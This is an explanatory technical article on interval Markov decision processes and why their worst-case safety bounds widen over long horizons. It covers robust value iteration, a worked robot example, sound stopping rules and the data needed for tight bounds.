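# Why safety bounds from interval Markov decision processes widen over long horizons, and what coupled uncertainty sets can do about it

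## What is an interval Markov decision process, and how is its worst case computed?

An interval Markov decision process is a model of a system that moves by chance among a finite number of states. The modeller knows only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. Engineers and computer scientists use these models to check safety claims about machines that act step by step, such as robots, vehicles and automated controllers. They compute the highest probability of failure, or the lowest probability of success, that the limits allow. If the true probabilities lie within their limits, the real system can do no worse than the computed figure.

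Over many steps, these bounds can become so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Some of the widening reflects uncertainty about the system, and some comes from the computation, which uses the worst probabilities for each state separately, even when one physical cause determines them all. Distinguishing these two sources requires knowing what the model contains and how the bounds are computed.

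### States, actions and policies

An interval Markov decision process builds on the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions. Each state-action pair has a probability distribution over the next state. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while others also depend on the time or the full history so far.

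Most safety questions about an MDP concern reachability, the probability that the system enters a given set of states within a given number of steps. That number is the horizon, and it may be unlimited. When the set contains failures, the controller should keep this probability low. Reach-avoid questions concern the probability that the system reaches a target without entering a bad state on the way, which the controller should keep high.

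Take an invented example. A warehouse robot stands in an aisle and has to get to its charging dock. It can take a short cut, which leads past a ledge or down a ramp, or a detour, which leads only to the ramp. The model has five states: aisle, ledge, ramp, fallen and docked. A robot that has fallen or docked stays where it is. From the ledge it falls with probability 0.4 and otherwise docks; from the ramp it falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise docks. The operator has measured those two places thoroughly but knows less about the aisle:

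| Action in the aisle | Fallen | Ledge | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Detour | 0 to 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 to 1 |

Every run of this robot ends within two steps, either on the floor or at the dock, so the probabilities of failure and success add up to 1. In a model where the system can run forever without failing or succeeding, a low probability of failure does not imply a high probability of success, so a verifier (the person or program doing the check) has to compute the two separately.

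### Intervals and the adversary

The table mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) calls aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, so the same robot on the same short cut sometimes falls and sometimes does not. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. The paper's example is a car whose mass the engineer knows only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Without further information, the engineer has no justification for treating the mass as a random quantity. An interval MDP represents aleatoric uncertainty with probabilities and epistemic uncertainty with limits on those probabilities.

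For state s and action a, the set Γ(s,a) contains every distribution p over the next state t for which each probability p(t) lies between its lower and upper limits. Such a distribution exists exactly when the lower limits add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. The set Γ(s,a) is a credal set, or closed convex set of probability distributions.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, part of an interval is often impossible to reach. Badings and colleagues give an example with two successors, whose probabilities are limited to 0.5–0.8 and 0.2–0.4. The first successor's probability must be at least 0.6, because the second's is at most 0.4. In the robot's short cut, the ledge's probability can't reach its limits of 0.2 and 0.5, because the limits on the other two successors keep it between 0.25 and 0.49.

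To find the worst case, the verifier imagines an adversary who works against the claim being checked. In each state s, the controller chooses an action a, the adversary chooses a distribution from the set Γ(s,a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. If the claim is that failure is unlikely, the adversary chooses distributions to make failure as likely as possible. Reversing the adversary's aim gives the best-case bound.

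Most of what follows depends on the assumption that an interval MDP is rectangular, meaning that the distribution the adversary picks for one state and action does not restrict its pick for any other. The uncertainty set, which contains every transition model the verifier regards as possible, is then the product of the sets Γ(s,a). This assumption misrepresents the car of uncertain mass. A single mass determines how the car accelerates in every state, but a rectangular model allows the car to be heavy in one state and light in the next.

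A correct bound is called vacuous if it rules out almost nothing, such as an upper bound of 0.999 on the probability of failure or a lower bound of 0.001 on the probability of success. A vacuous bound means that the uncertainty set contains some model that is nearly certain to fail. That model may be very different from the real system, so the bound is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

### Where the intervals come from

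Many intervals are confidence intervals estimated from observed transitions. The operator sends the robot through the short cut many times, counts the outcomes and puts a margin around each frequency. The number of trips needed can be calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. Estimating one probability to within 0.02 with 99% confidence takes about 6,600 trips. If a model has a thousand uncertain transitions, and all of them must lie within margins of that size at once with 99% confidence, each pair of a state and an action must be tried about 15,300 times. The resulting guarantee has the same confidence level, so a computed failure bound of 0.28 means that the failure probability is at most 0.28 unless the data were unrepresentative to a degree that happens at most one time in a hundred.

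Intervals also arise without any sampling, when the verifier replaces a continuous system by a finite one. This is called a finite abstraction. The verifier cuts the continuous space of positions and speeds into regions and treats each region as one state. The probability of jumping from one region to another depends on where in the first region the system stands, so the verifier records the lowest and the highest value over all those points. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) represents its finite abstractions in this way and computes robust policies for them with the algorithm described below, which the model checkers PRISM and Storm implement. (A model checker is a program that tests a model against a formal specification.)

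The two sources often combine. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe abstractions whose limits come from samples together with regularity assumptions, such as a known Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the system's behaviour can change from one point to the next. They also distinguish stable from unstable interval MDPs, which matters again for deciding when to stop computing. An interval MDP is stable if every transition either has a lower limit above zero or is impossible. It is unstable if some transition has a lower limit of zero and a positive upper limit, because the adversary can then delete that transition. The robot's detour, with its fall probability of 0 to 0.02, makes the example unstable. For stable models, Bahmani and colleagues show that even elaborate requirements on behaviour over time,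 such as visiting one region again and again while never staying in another, reduce to reachability, which is one reason reachability gets so much attention.

Such bounds matter especially to verifiers of AI systems that plan with a model of the world learned from data. Badings and colleagues point out that estimated probabilities carry statistical error and that the best policies are usually very sensitive to small changes in them, so a guarantee computed from the estimates alone may fail in the real environment. A bound that holds for every model in the uncertainty set also holds for the real environment if the set contains it.

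### Robust value iteration

Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean introduced interval MDPs in the late 1990s under the name bounded-parameter MDPs. Their journal article, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), presents them as an efficiently solvable special case of an older, more general class, MDPs with imprecise parameters. Their 1997 paper, *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, had already described the central algorithm. Each state in such a model has a range of possible values rather than a single value, and the algorithm, which they called interval value iteration, computes both ends of that range. The worst-case half is now usually called robust value iteration.

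Their convergence results assumed discounting, in which later rewards count for less. Discounting makes little sense for a safety claim, since a crash in step 500 is as bad as a crash in step 5. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, dropped this assumption. They treated reachability as a reward problem, giving a reward of 1 for entering the target set and then moving the system to a final state with no further reward. The total reward of a run is then 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is the reachability probability. They wrote out the proofs for the more favourable end of the window and stated that the results for the pessimistic end follow in the same way. Robust MDPs, a wider family whose uncertainty sets need not consist of intervals, have been an active research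 field since the mid-2000s (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

For a horizon of K steps, the recursion runs backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the worst-case probability of failure from state s with k steps left.

V₀(s) = 1 if s is a failure state, and 0 otherwise.

For k = 1, 2, …, K: Vₖ(s) = 1 if s is a failure state, and otherwise

Vₖ(s) = min over actions a of { max over p in Γ(s,a) of Σₜ p(t) · Vₖ₋₁(t) }.

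The sum is the probability of failing later, averaged over the next state t. The adversary takes the inner maximum and the controller takes the outer minimum. If the policy is given, the minimum disappears and a is the action the policy prescribes. For a reach-avoid claim, the controller maximises and the adversary minimises, with target states given the value 1 and bad states the value 0.

With an unbounded horizon there is no last step to start from. The worst-case probability V then satisfies the same equation with V on both sides:

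An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each transition probability instead of an exact value, so each state s and action a has a set Γ(s,a) of possible probability distributions p over next states t. If V(s) is the worst-case probability of reaching a failure state from s when actions are chosen to minimize it, then V(s) = min over a of { max over p in Γ(s,a) of Σₜ p(t) · V(t) }, with V(s) = 1 for failure states.

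This equation can have several solutions. Suppose the robot can enter a waiting state that always leads back to itself. For that state the equation is V = V, which any probability satisfies, but the correct value is 0 because a robot that waits forever never falls. In general, the correct answer is the smallest solution, and the sequence V₀, V₁, V₂, … increases towards it.

### The adversary's choice in one row

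Each inner maximum is a small linear optimisation that can be solved without optimisation software. The algorithm first gives every successor its lower limit. These limits add up to at most 1, and the algorithm gives any remaining probability to the successor with the highest value until it reaches its upper limit, then to the one with the next highest value, and so on until none is left. For the most favourable case, it uses the opposite order. The true ranking of the states isn't known in advance, so the algorithm sorts them by the current estimates Vₖ₋₁ and sorts again in the next round.

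If the robot takes the short cut with two steps left, its next state will have value 1 (fallen), 0.4 (ledge) or 0.1 (ramp). The lower limits on the probabilities of these states are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.71, so the adversary has the remaining 0.29 of probability to distribute.

In the worst case, we assign the leftover probability to the fallen state first. Adding 0.04 brings it to its limit of 0.05 and leaves 0.25. The ledge has room for 0.3 more, so all of the 0.25 goes there and raises it to 0.45. The ramp stays at 0.5. In the best case, we start with the ramp. Adding 0.2 brings it to its limit of 0.7, the remaining 0.09 goes to the ledge, and the fallen state stays at 0.01.

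| Successor | Value | Limits | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ledge | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Ramp | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Probability of failure | | | 0.28 | 0.196 |

The worst case is 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.28. The best case is 0.01 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.4 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.196. Using the upper limit for every probability would give 0.32, but those limits add up to 1.25, so they cannot describe any possible behaviour of the robot.

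An exchange argument shows that the greedy order is correct. Shifting probability from one successor to another with a higher value raises the total, and the procedure stops only when no such shift is possible. Comparing the corners of Γ(s,a) provides a brute-force check, because a linear function on the set takes its maximum at a corner. At each corner, all the probabilities except at most one equal their lower or upper limits. The short cut has four corners, with failure probabilities of 0.196, 0.22, 0.256 and 0.28.

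The full recursion also minimizes over the controller's actions. The detour leads to a fall with probability 0.02 at worst and otherwise to the ramp, so its worst case is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118. This is lower than the short cut's worst case, so the controller takes the detour, and V₂ for the aisle is 0.118. With one step left, the worst cases are 0.05 for the short cut and 0.02 for the detour.

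### Why the recursion is exact

Rectangularity ensures that a chain of local worst cases gives the worst case for the whole run, which we can show by induction. Assume that Vₖ₋₁(t) is the true worst-case probability of failure from every state t with k−1 steps left. At state s, with k steps left, the adversary picks a distribution p over the next states. After a move to t, the probability of failure is at most Vₖ₋₁(t), so the total is at most Σₜ p(t) · Vₖ₋₁(t). The adversary can reach this bound because choosing p at s doesn't restrict its other choices. For example, it can choose both the worst continuation from the ledge and the worst continuation from the ramp.

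Without rectangularity, the recursion still gives a valid upper bound on the probability of failure. But the worst continuation from the ledge might require a slippery floor and the worst one from the ramp a dry floor, in which case no single model in the uncertainty set attains the bound. Computing the true worst case over such a coupled set is hard in general, so verifiers often accept the rectangular bound. The recursion also lets the adversary choose a new distribution each time the system returns to a state. Over a bounded horizon, it is therefore exact for a time-varying adversary, but not necessarily for a static one, which must fix all the probabilities before the start.

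### What the computation costs

The credal set of a single row can have millions of corners. With 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are 3,879,876. At each corner, ten successors are at the upper limit, ten are at the lower, and one takes the remaining 2/42. Listing every corner would be impractical for large models, but sorting the states makes this unnecessary. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, state that one inner step takes on the order of n log n operations for n states, nearly all of them for sorting. Since every row uses the same ranking of states, a program can sort once per round and then fill in each row in a single pass.

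A horizon of K steps takes K rounds, so the total work is polynomial in the size of the model and proportional to K. The computation is also fast in practice. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, ran a 200-step reachability query on 35 models, the largest with tens of millions of transitions. On the largest model, PRISM took 1,235 seconds, while their program took 372 seconds on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics card. The graphics card can process many states at once because the adversary chooses each row independently.

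Over an unbounded horizon, the worst case of a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time by linear programming. Finding the best policy against the adversary may be harder. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that the discounted version of this problem is at least as hard as deciding the winner of a parity game, a two-player game on a graph for which no polynomial algorithm was known when the paper appeared in April 2026. The construction only needs sets in which the adversary may send the system to any listed successor with any probability. Those are intervals from 0 to 1, so the result also applies to interval MDPs. Badings and colleagues describe the computation of robust policies under rectangularity as polynomial without this qualification. In the discounted setting, that holds if the discount factor is fixed in advance,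 because Pérez shows that robust policy iteration then runs in polynomial time.

Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) state a theorem that interval value iteration converges in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the model. This cannot hold in general, because an ordinary Markov chain (an MDP with one action per state) is an interval MDP whose lower and upper limits coincide, and value iteration needs exponentially many updates even on simple Markov chains, as Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues note in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Each round does shrink the error, in a suitably weighted measure, but the factor can be exponentially close to 1. The 2008 proof that the sequence converges does not depend on the number of rounds, so it remains reliable.

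### When to stop

With a bounded horizon, the program stops after K rounds and the answer is exact, apart from rounding. With an unbounded horizon, the sequence V₀, V₁, … converges to the answer but generally never reaches it. Many programs stop when two successive rounds differ by less than a small tolerance. This rule is unsound because the values can change very little each round while they are still far from the limit.

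Haddad and Monmege built a chain that shows the effect. It has 21 states in a line and starts in the middle. The first coin toss moves the system one place left or right, and each later toss either moves it one place further out or returns it to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of ending at the left-hand end is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, the model checker PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.000977 without a warning. With a tolerance relative to the size of the values, it returned 0.198. In 2017, Baier, Klein and colleagues repeated the test in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* with a 41-state model whose correct answer is also 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0.

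The sequence approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the probability it is computing. If that is the worst-case probability of success, the early figure is cautious but still valid, because the robot will reach its dock at least that often. An underestimate of the worst-case probability of failure, however, is too optimistic to serve as a guarantee. In the 21-state chain, with the left-hand end as the failure state, stopping early would have certified a failure probability of less than one in a thousand for a system that fails half the time.

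As a remedy, Haddad and Monmege propose running a second sequence that starts from 1 everywhere, except in states that can never lead to the target, and descends. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. On the 21-state chain, this took 10,548 rounds and gave the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. They also derive a limit on the number of rounds from the smallest transition probability and the length of the longest route to an end state, which comes to about 71,000 for this chain.

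Before computing the descending sequence, the program must find the groups of states in which the system can remain indefinitely and merge or remove them. Otherwise a value that starts at 1 can stay there forever, as it does in the waiting state that leads only to itself. Haddad and Monmege show how to do this for interval models in polynomial time, without listing corners. In their version, the same player chooses both the action and the distribution. This covers a fixed policy facing an adversary, or a search for the worst policy together with the worst probabilities, but not a controller who works against the adversary.

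*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) gives sound stopping rules for this game, and its prototype solves models with a million states in under a minute. The efficient method requires that the successors of each action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain, which for intervals is the stability condition of Bahmani and colleagues. If the adversary can delete transitions, a controller who maximises success still has an efficient method that is guaranteed to stop. A controller who minimises failure must choose between a fast method that converges but has no reliable stopping rule and a guaranteed method that writes out the game with every corner of the uncertainty sets, which takes exponential memory. Meggendorfer and colleagues also report that PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl both use an unsound stopping rule on interval models. The documentation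 in Mathiesen and colleagues supports this for IntervalMDP.jl, since for an infinite horizon the user sets a tolerance on the difference between the last two iterations.

A verifier who does not trust the stopping rule can check a proposed answer directly. The answer can be any set of numbers U(s) between 0 and 1, with U(s) = 1 in the failure states. If applying one round of the recursion to U raises none of these numbers, then U is a valid upper bound on the worst-case probability of failure. This is because V₀ is at most U and each round preserves that order, so every Vₖ is at most U, as is their limit. The check works however U was produced, even if U is the output of an unsound program with a little added to each entry. If the round is carried out in exact arithmetic, passing the check proves the bound, while failing it leaves the bound unproven.

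## How fast can the bounds widen as the horizon grows?

The smallest interval model of a machine that can fail has two states, working and failed. At each step a working machine fails with some probability p, and the engineer knows only that p lies between 0.0005 and 0.002. A failed machine stays failed. The machine survives H steps with probability (1−p)^H, so it fails within H steps with probability 1 − (1−p)^H. This probability rises with p, so robust value iteration uses 0.002 at every step for the upper bound and 0.0005 for the lower one.

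| Horizon (steps) | Lowest failure probability | Highest failure probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Only one probability is uncertain here, and it matters in only one state, so independence between states cannot explain the widening. Each bound is the exact failure probability of a machine that the interval allows. An engineer who can't tell a machine with p = 0.0005 from one with p = 0.002 doesn't know whether the chance of failure within 1,000 steps is 0.39 or 0.86.

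The width peaks at 0.47 after about 920 steps and then shrinks, because both ends approach 1. The interval is narrow at 10,000 steps because every machine in the set is almost certain to fail by then. For small probabilities, the height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two limits. A ratio of 2 gives a peak width of about 0.25, a ratio of 4 gives 0.47 and a ratio of 10 gives 0.70. Dividing both limits by ten leaves the height unchanged and moves the peak to about 9,200 steps.

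If the lower limit is 0, the width never shrinks. With limits of 0 and 0.002, the lower bound stays at 0 for every horizon, while the upper bound passes 0.999 after about 3,450 steps. Over an unlimited horizon the interval is exactly [0, 1], because the set contains both a machine that never fails and one that is certain to fail eventually. This would still be true if the upper limit were one in a billion.

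Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, with three states whose one-step behaviour differs by at most ε. For any positive ε, these states eventually reach a goal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* that the same sensitivity limits what an algorithm can learn from data. Small changes in the transition probabilities cause small changes in the result over a finite horizon, but can cause large ones over an unlimited horizon. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a given accuracy from a number of samples that depends only on the size of the model, the accuracy and the confidence level. The algorithm also needs some knowledge of the transition probabilities.

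### A limit for every model

Take two models with the same states and the same failure states, and fix one policy, so that each model has a single distribution, or row, for each state. Suppose that the two rows for any state differ by at most d in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (For the warehouse robot's short cut, two allowed rows can differ by up to 0.24, because the ledge's probability can lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.49.) Then the two models' probabilities of failing within H steps differ by at most

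1 − (1−d)^H ≤ Hd.

To prove this, we run both models together from the same starting state and keep them in the same state for as long as possible. Suppose both are in state s, where their rows are p and q. For each next state t, the rows share probability min(p(t), q(t)). These shared amounts sum to 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q, which is at least 1−d. With probability equal to this sum, we draw one next state in proportion to the shared amounts and move both models to it. Otherwise, we draw the two next states separately from what remains of each row. Each model still moves according to its own row's probabilities. After the two runs separate, we let them continue independently.

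Runs that are still together stay together for one more step with probability at least 1−d, so they stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1−d)^H. Two runs that never separate visit the same states, so either both fail or neither does. The failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most the probability that the runs separate, which is at most 1 − (1−d)^H. Since each step adds at most d to the probability of separation, the difference is also at most Hd.

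The argument still holds if a model's row for a state changes between visits, so the limit also covers a time-varying adversary. The limit holds for every policy, so it also holds for the lowest failure probability a controller can achieve in each model.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general form of the limit that covers models with continuous states and any event that depends on the first H steps. They also showed that no smaller limit holds in general, by comparing a state that never fails with one that fails with probability ε at each step. After k steps, the two failure probabilities differ by exactly 1 − (1−ε)^k.

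Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reach the same formula by tracking the overlap between the two models' distributions over states. They measure the error in a row as the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so their version has ε/2 in place of d. They also explain that many older error bounds are loose because their proofs add a full one-step error at every step, so that over a long horizon the total misplaced probability exceeds 1.

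For the machine above, d is 0.0015. At 100 steps, the limit is 0.14 and the actual width is 0.13. At 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.78 and the actual width is 0.47. At 10,000 steps, the limit is almost 1 but the actual width is 0.01, because the proof counts every separation as a difference in outcome, while two separated machines have almost certainly both failed by then.

### Why some long-horizon bounds stay narrow

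Suppose the machine completes its job with probability 0.01 at each step and then stops. Over an unlimited horizon, it fails with probability p/(p + 0.01), which lies between 0.048 and 0.167. The bounds settle near these values within about 500 steps and then stop widening, although 1 − (1−d)^H continues to rise towards 1.

A sharper limit counts only the separations that happen while the outcome is still open. Let N be the number of steps before one of the two models reaches absorption, meaning a state such as "failed" or "finished" that neither model ever leaves. For the runs to separate on step t+1, they must still be together and unabsorbed after t steps, which has a probability of at most P(N > t). They then separate with probability at most d. Adding up over all steps gives

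difference in failure probability ≤ d · [P(N > 0) + P(N > 1) + P(N > 2) + …] = d · E(N),

where E(N) is the expected number of steps before absorption. For a horizon of H steps the sum stops after H terms, so the limit never exceeds Hd. Either model may supply E(N), and the faster one gives the better limit. The machine with p = 0.002 runs for 1/0.012, or about 83 steps on average. Multiplying by 0.0015 gives 0.125, close to the actual width of 0.119.

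Spork and colleagues attribute this limit to earlier work in control theory and show that it cannot be improved in general. In their example, one state reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 − ε/p, where 1/p is the expected number of steps from either state. If runs last ten steps on average, a one-step error of 0.001 changes the probability of reaching the goal by 0.01, however long the horizon is. If they last 400 steps, the same error can change it by 0.4.

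As Lobel and Parr point out, a discount factor γ has the same effect as absorption with probability 1−γ at each step, so it limits the effective length of a run to 1/(1−γ) steps. Results on discounted rewards can therefore look much more stable than results on safety, which have no such cut-off. The choice of formula matters even with a discount. With γ = 0.99 and a total variation error of 0.02 per row, the classical formula allows an error of almost twice the largest possible value, while Lobel and Parr's exact formula gives about two thirds of that value.

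Without a discount, a verifier has to establish how long runs last. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) studies how to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Its error bound replaces 1/(1−γ) with the policy's largest expected cost divided by the smallest cost of a step. This ratio is an upper limit on the expected time to the goal, but it isn't known in advance. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes instead that, from every state of an n-state model, the system reaches the target within n steps with probability at least p_T > 0. The verifier can compute p_T as a worst case over the uncertainty set. Every n steps, the run then ends with probability at least p_T, so runs last at most n/p_T steps on average. If the adversary can keep the system away from the target forever, p_T is 0 and the method gives no limit.

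These limits all use absolute errors. Small relative errors can have much less effect over long runs. In the machine with a job, the odds of failing rather than finishing are p to 0.01, so an engineer who knows p to within 10% knows the odds to within 10%, even if both probabilities are tiny and the machine runs for years. *Multi-scale metastable dynamics and the asymptotic stationary distribution of perturbed Markov chains* (2014) proves a general result for chains with a fixed number of states. If the ratio between corresponding transition probabilities in two chains tends to 1, so does the ratio between their chances of hitting one set before another, even when the number of steps grows without limit. The condition fails for an interval that starts at 0, because its possible values can differ by any factor.

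### From visits to horizons

Data about rare failures usually produce such an interval. If a machine has worked n times without failing, its failure probability p could be 0, and the data only limit how large p could be. The exact 95% upper limit u is the value at which n successes in a row have a probability of 5%, so (1−u)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. Solving for u gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

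Inserting the limit into the one-state model gives an upper bound on failure within H steps:

1 − (1−u)^H = 1 − 0.05^(H/n).

Only the ratio of horizon to visits matters. For a horizon of 1,000 steps:

| Visits without a failure | Upper limit per step | Upper bound on failure within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | about 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 1% |

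We can check the 63% without modeling single steps. Three thousand visits amount to three complete runs of 1,000 steps. If we record only that all three runs succeeded, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure probability of a run is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), which is also 63%. The interval model therefore doesn't loosen the bound in this example. The bound is weak because three successful runs are weak evidence, and a better algorithm can't tighten it without further assumptions.

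The margin must suit rare events, however. Hoeffding's inequality ignores how rare a failure is, so after 3,000 clean visits it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.022, compared with 0.001 from the exact zero-failure formula. The bound on the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is then practically 1. Lowering the per-step limit to 0.0001 would take about 150 million clean visits with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 30,000 with the exact formula. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) learns interval MDPs from samples using Clopper-Pearson intervals, which include the zero-failure formula as a special case. The paper describes the intervals of an earlier sampling method as very loose.

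The link between data and duration also holds in larger models. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) shows that, in reachability problems, a learning algorithm needs at least on the order of B/ε² samples for each state and action to come within ε of the best policy, where B bounds the time a run spends before it settles. Doubling that time doubles the minimum number of samples. A verifier who combines Hoeffding margins with the limit d · E(N) needs four times as much data for the same doubling, because those margins shrink only with the square root of the number of samples.

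The bounds stop widening if the verifier knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001 and sees enough visits without a failure. After about 3,000 such visits, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure transition doesn't exist, and the failure bound drops from 63% at 1,000 steps to 0 at every horizon. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) adopts an assumption of this kind, citing an argument that it is light and realistic in many scenarios. The assumption is reasonable for a communication protocol whose random choices have known probabilities. It is unsuitable for a machine that may break down once in a million steps, because it rules out the breakdown that the verifier is looking for.

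### Interval bounds and added error terms

Interval models' reputation for coping well with long horizons comes mainly from work on finite abstractions. The older method replaces a continuous system with an ordinary MDP, computes one probability and adds an error term for the approximation. In *IMPaCT*, which presents a tool for building interval MDPs, Wooding and Lavaei (2024) give this term as the product of the horizon, the volume of the state space, the cell size and a constant for how quickly the transition probabilities vary, so it grows without limit as the horizon does. They conclude that ordinary MDPs are impractical for infinite-horizon properties and recommend interval MDPs, whose guarantees extend to unlimited horizons.

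Adding up the one-step errors works well in a small example from Bian and Abate. Their weather model has a continuous humidity level, which they divide into 1,000 cells to estimate the chance of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The finite model gives 0.3654, with a stated margin of 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.3658. Their rule for choosing the cells guarantees a one-step error of only 0.002, which would make the margin 0.006, but the exact answer is well inside both margins. Over 1,000 days, a one-step error of 0.002 would add up to a margin of 2. The formula 1 − (1−d)^H reduces this to 0.86, which is still almost useless.

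Interval bounds remain valid at every horizon because the limits already cover every point in each cell, so the verifier doesn't have to add an error term afterwards. But a valid bound can still be vacuous. If the one-state machine has a lower limit of 0, its interval is [0, 1], and an engineer learns as little from that as from an error term larger than 1.

When intervals do better, it is usually because runs end. For the machine with a job, adding an error term of 0.0015 per step gives 15 after 10,000 steps, while the interval bounds stay at 0.048 and 0.167. The interval recursion applies the uncertainty only to runs that have not ended, and it weights each error by its effect on the outcome.

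An ordinary MDP can share this advantage if the error is handled inside the recursion. In *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) note that a one-step deviation δ generally reduces the guaranteed probability more as the horizon grows. Their method subtracts δ from the expected probability of success at every step, without letting the result fall below 0, and gives a valid lower bound even for properties with no time limit. For the machine with p = 0.0005 and δ = 0.0015, the lower bound on the probability of finishing the job satisfies V = 0.01 + 0.9895·V − 0.0015, so V is about 0.81, compared with 0.83 from the interval model. The bounds therefore differ greatly depending on whether errors are added at the end or handled within the recursion, and intervals are one way to handle them within it.

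Intervals are also often more precise. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) uses intervals to choose the transition probabilities of a small abstract model. The model's one-step error is no larger than that of a standard abstraction with the same cells, and the paper's bounds on how the error grows over time are smaller too. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) likewise reports that when errors are added separately, they generally grow linearly with time, and the results are commonly more conservative than those from interval abstractions.

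Their own example shows that a valid interval bound can be far from the true value even over a short horizon. A point on a line starts within 0.25 of the centre and moves at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is safe while it stays between −1 and 1. The true probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.9884. With cells of width 0.1, the interval model guarantees a probability of only 0.751, so its upper bound on the failure probability is 0.249, about 21 times the true value. With cells of width 0.02, the guarantee rises to 0.975. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that for any fixed horizon the bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink.

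A useful safety guarantee for this system has to specify a finite horizon, however fine the cells are. Gaussian noise can push the point any distance in one step, so the true probability of staying in the safe region forever is 0. An interval model with correctly computed limits gives 0 for both bounds, since every cell has a positive chance of leading outside.

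## Does it matter that the adversary may choose again at every step?

In the interval models described so far, the adversary's freedom to choose again on every visit to a state contributes little to the looseness of the bounds, although people often blame it because few real machines change so freely. Over an unlimited horizon, an adversary that must fix every probability before the start does as well as one that chooses again at each step. With a deadline, the two can differ, but the difference fades once most runs have ended. The freedom to choose again matters much more for coupled sets.

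### One unknown model or a changing one

An interval model can be read in two ways. In the static reading, the system has one fixed set of transition probabilities, which the verifier doesn't know. In the time-varying reading, the probabilities may take any allowed values at each step, and those values may depend on the whole history of the run. Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, call the static reading the uncertain Markov chain semantics and the time-varying reading the interval MDP semantics. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, call them "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step".

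The static reading suits epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. As Badings and colleagues point out, the same model is also a game in which an opponent picks the distribution at every state. Past data don't restrict the opponent's next pick. A car's unknown mass fits the static reading for the length of a trip. Gusts of wind fit the time-varying reading better, although real gusts come at random rather than at the worst moment.

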